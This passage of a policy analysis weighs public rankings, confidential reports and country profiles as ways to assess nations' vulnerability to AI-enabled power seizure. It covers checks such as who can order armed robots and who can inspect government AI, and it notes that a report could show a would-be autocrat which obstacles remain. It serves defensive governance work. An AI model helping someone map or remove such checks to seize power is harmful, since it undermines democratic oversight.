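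Of these options, a public ranking has the weakest case for measuring vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure. There are no past AI-enabled seizures to test the weights against, so a country's place would depend heavily on choices that its government could fairly dispute. The ranking would be most useful where a government cared about its reputation abroad and domestic critics had no other way to get attention.

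Confidential reports suit technical weaknesses that a plotter could exploit. They also suit governments that want help and have a parliament strong enough to demand a copy. But if the president controls everyone who would receive the report, it could help the president identify the remaining obstacles to seizing power.

Profiles avoid the worst of both problems. They could cover whether one person can order armed robots to act, whether anyone outside the executive can inspect the government's most powerful AI, and whether officials have tested those protections. Each finding would come with its evidence and level of certainty, and a government's refusal to answer would itself count as a finding. A legislator could cite a single finding at a hearing without defending an entire index. The producer could still set a public threshold, for example by naming every country where one person can give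 such orders alone.

Journalists would count the bad answers and rank countries by the total. The producer couldn't prevent that, but it could publish a warning about how little the total means, and it wouldn't have to defend a country's move from 41st to 46th place.
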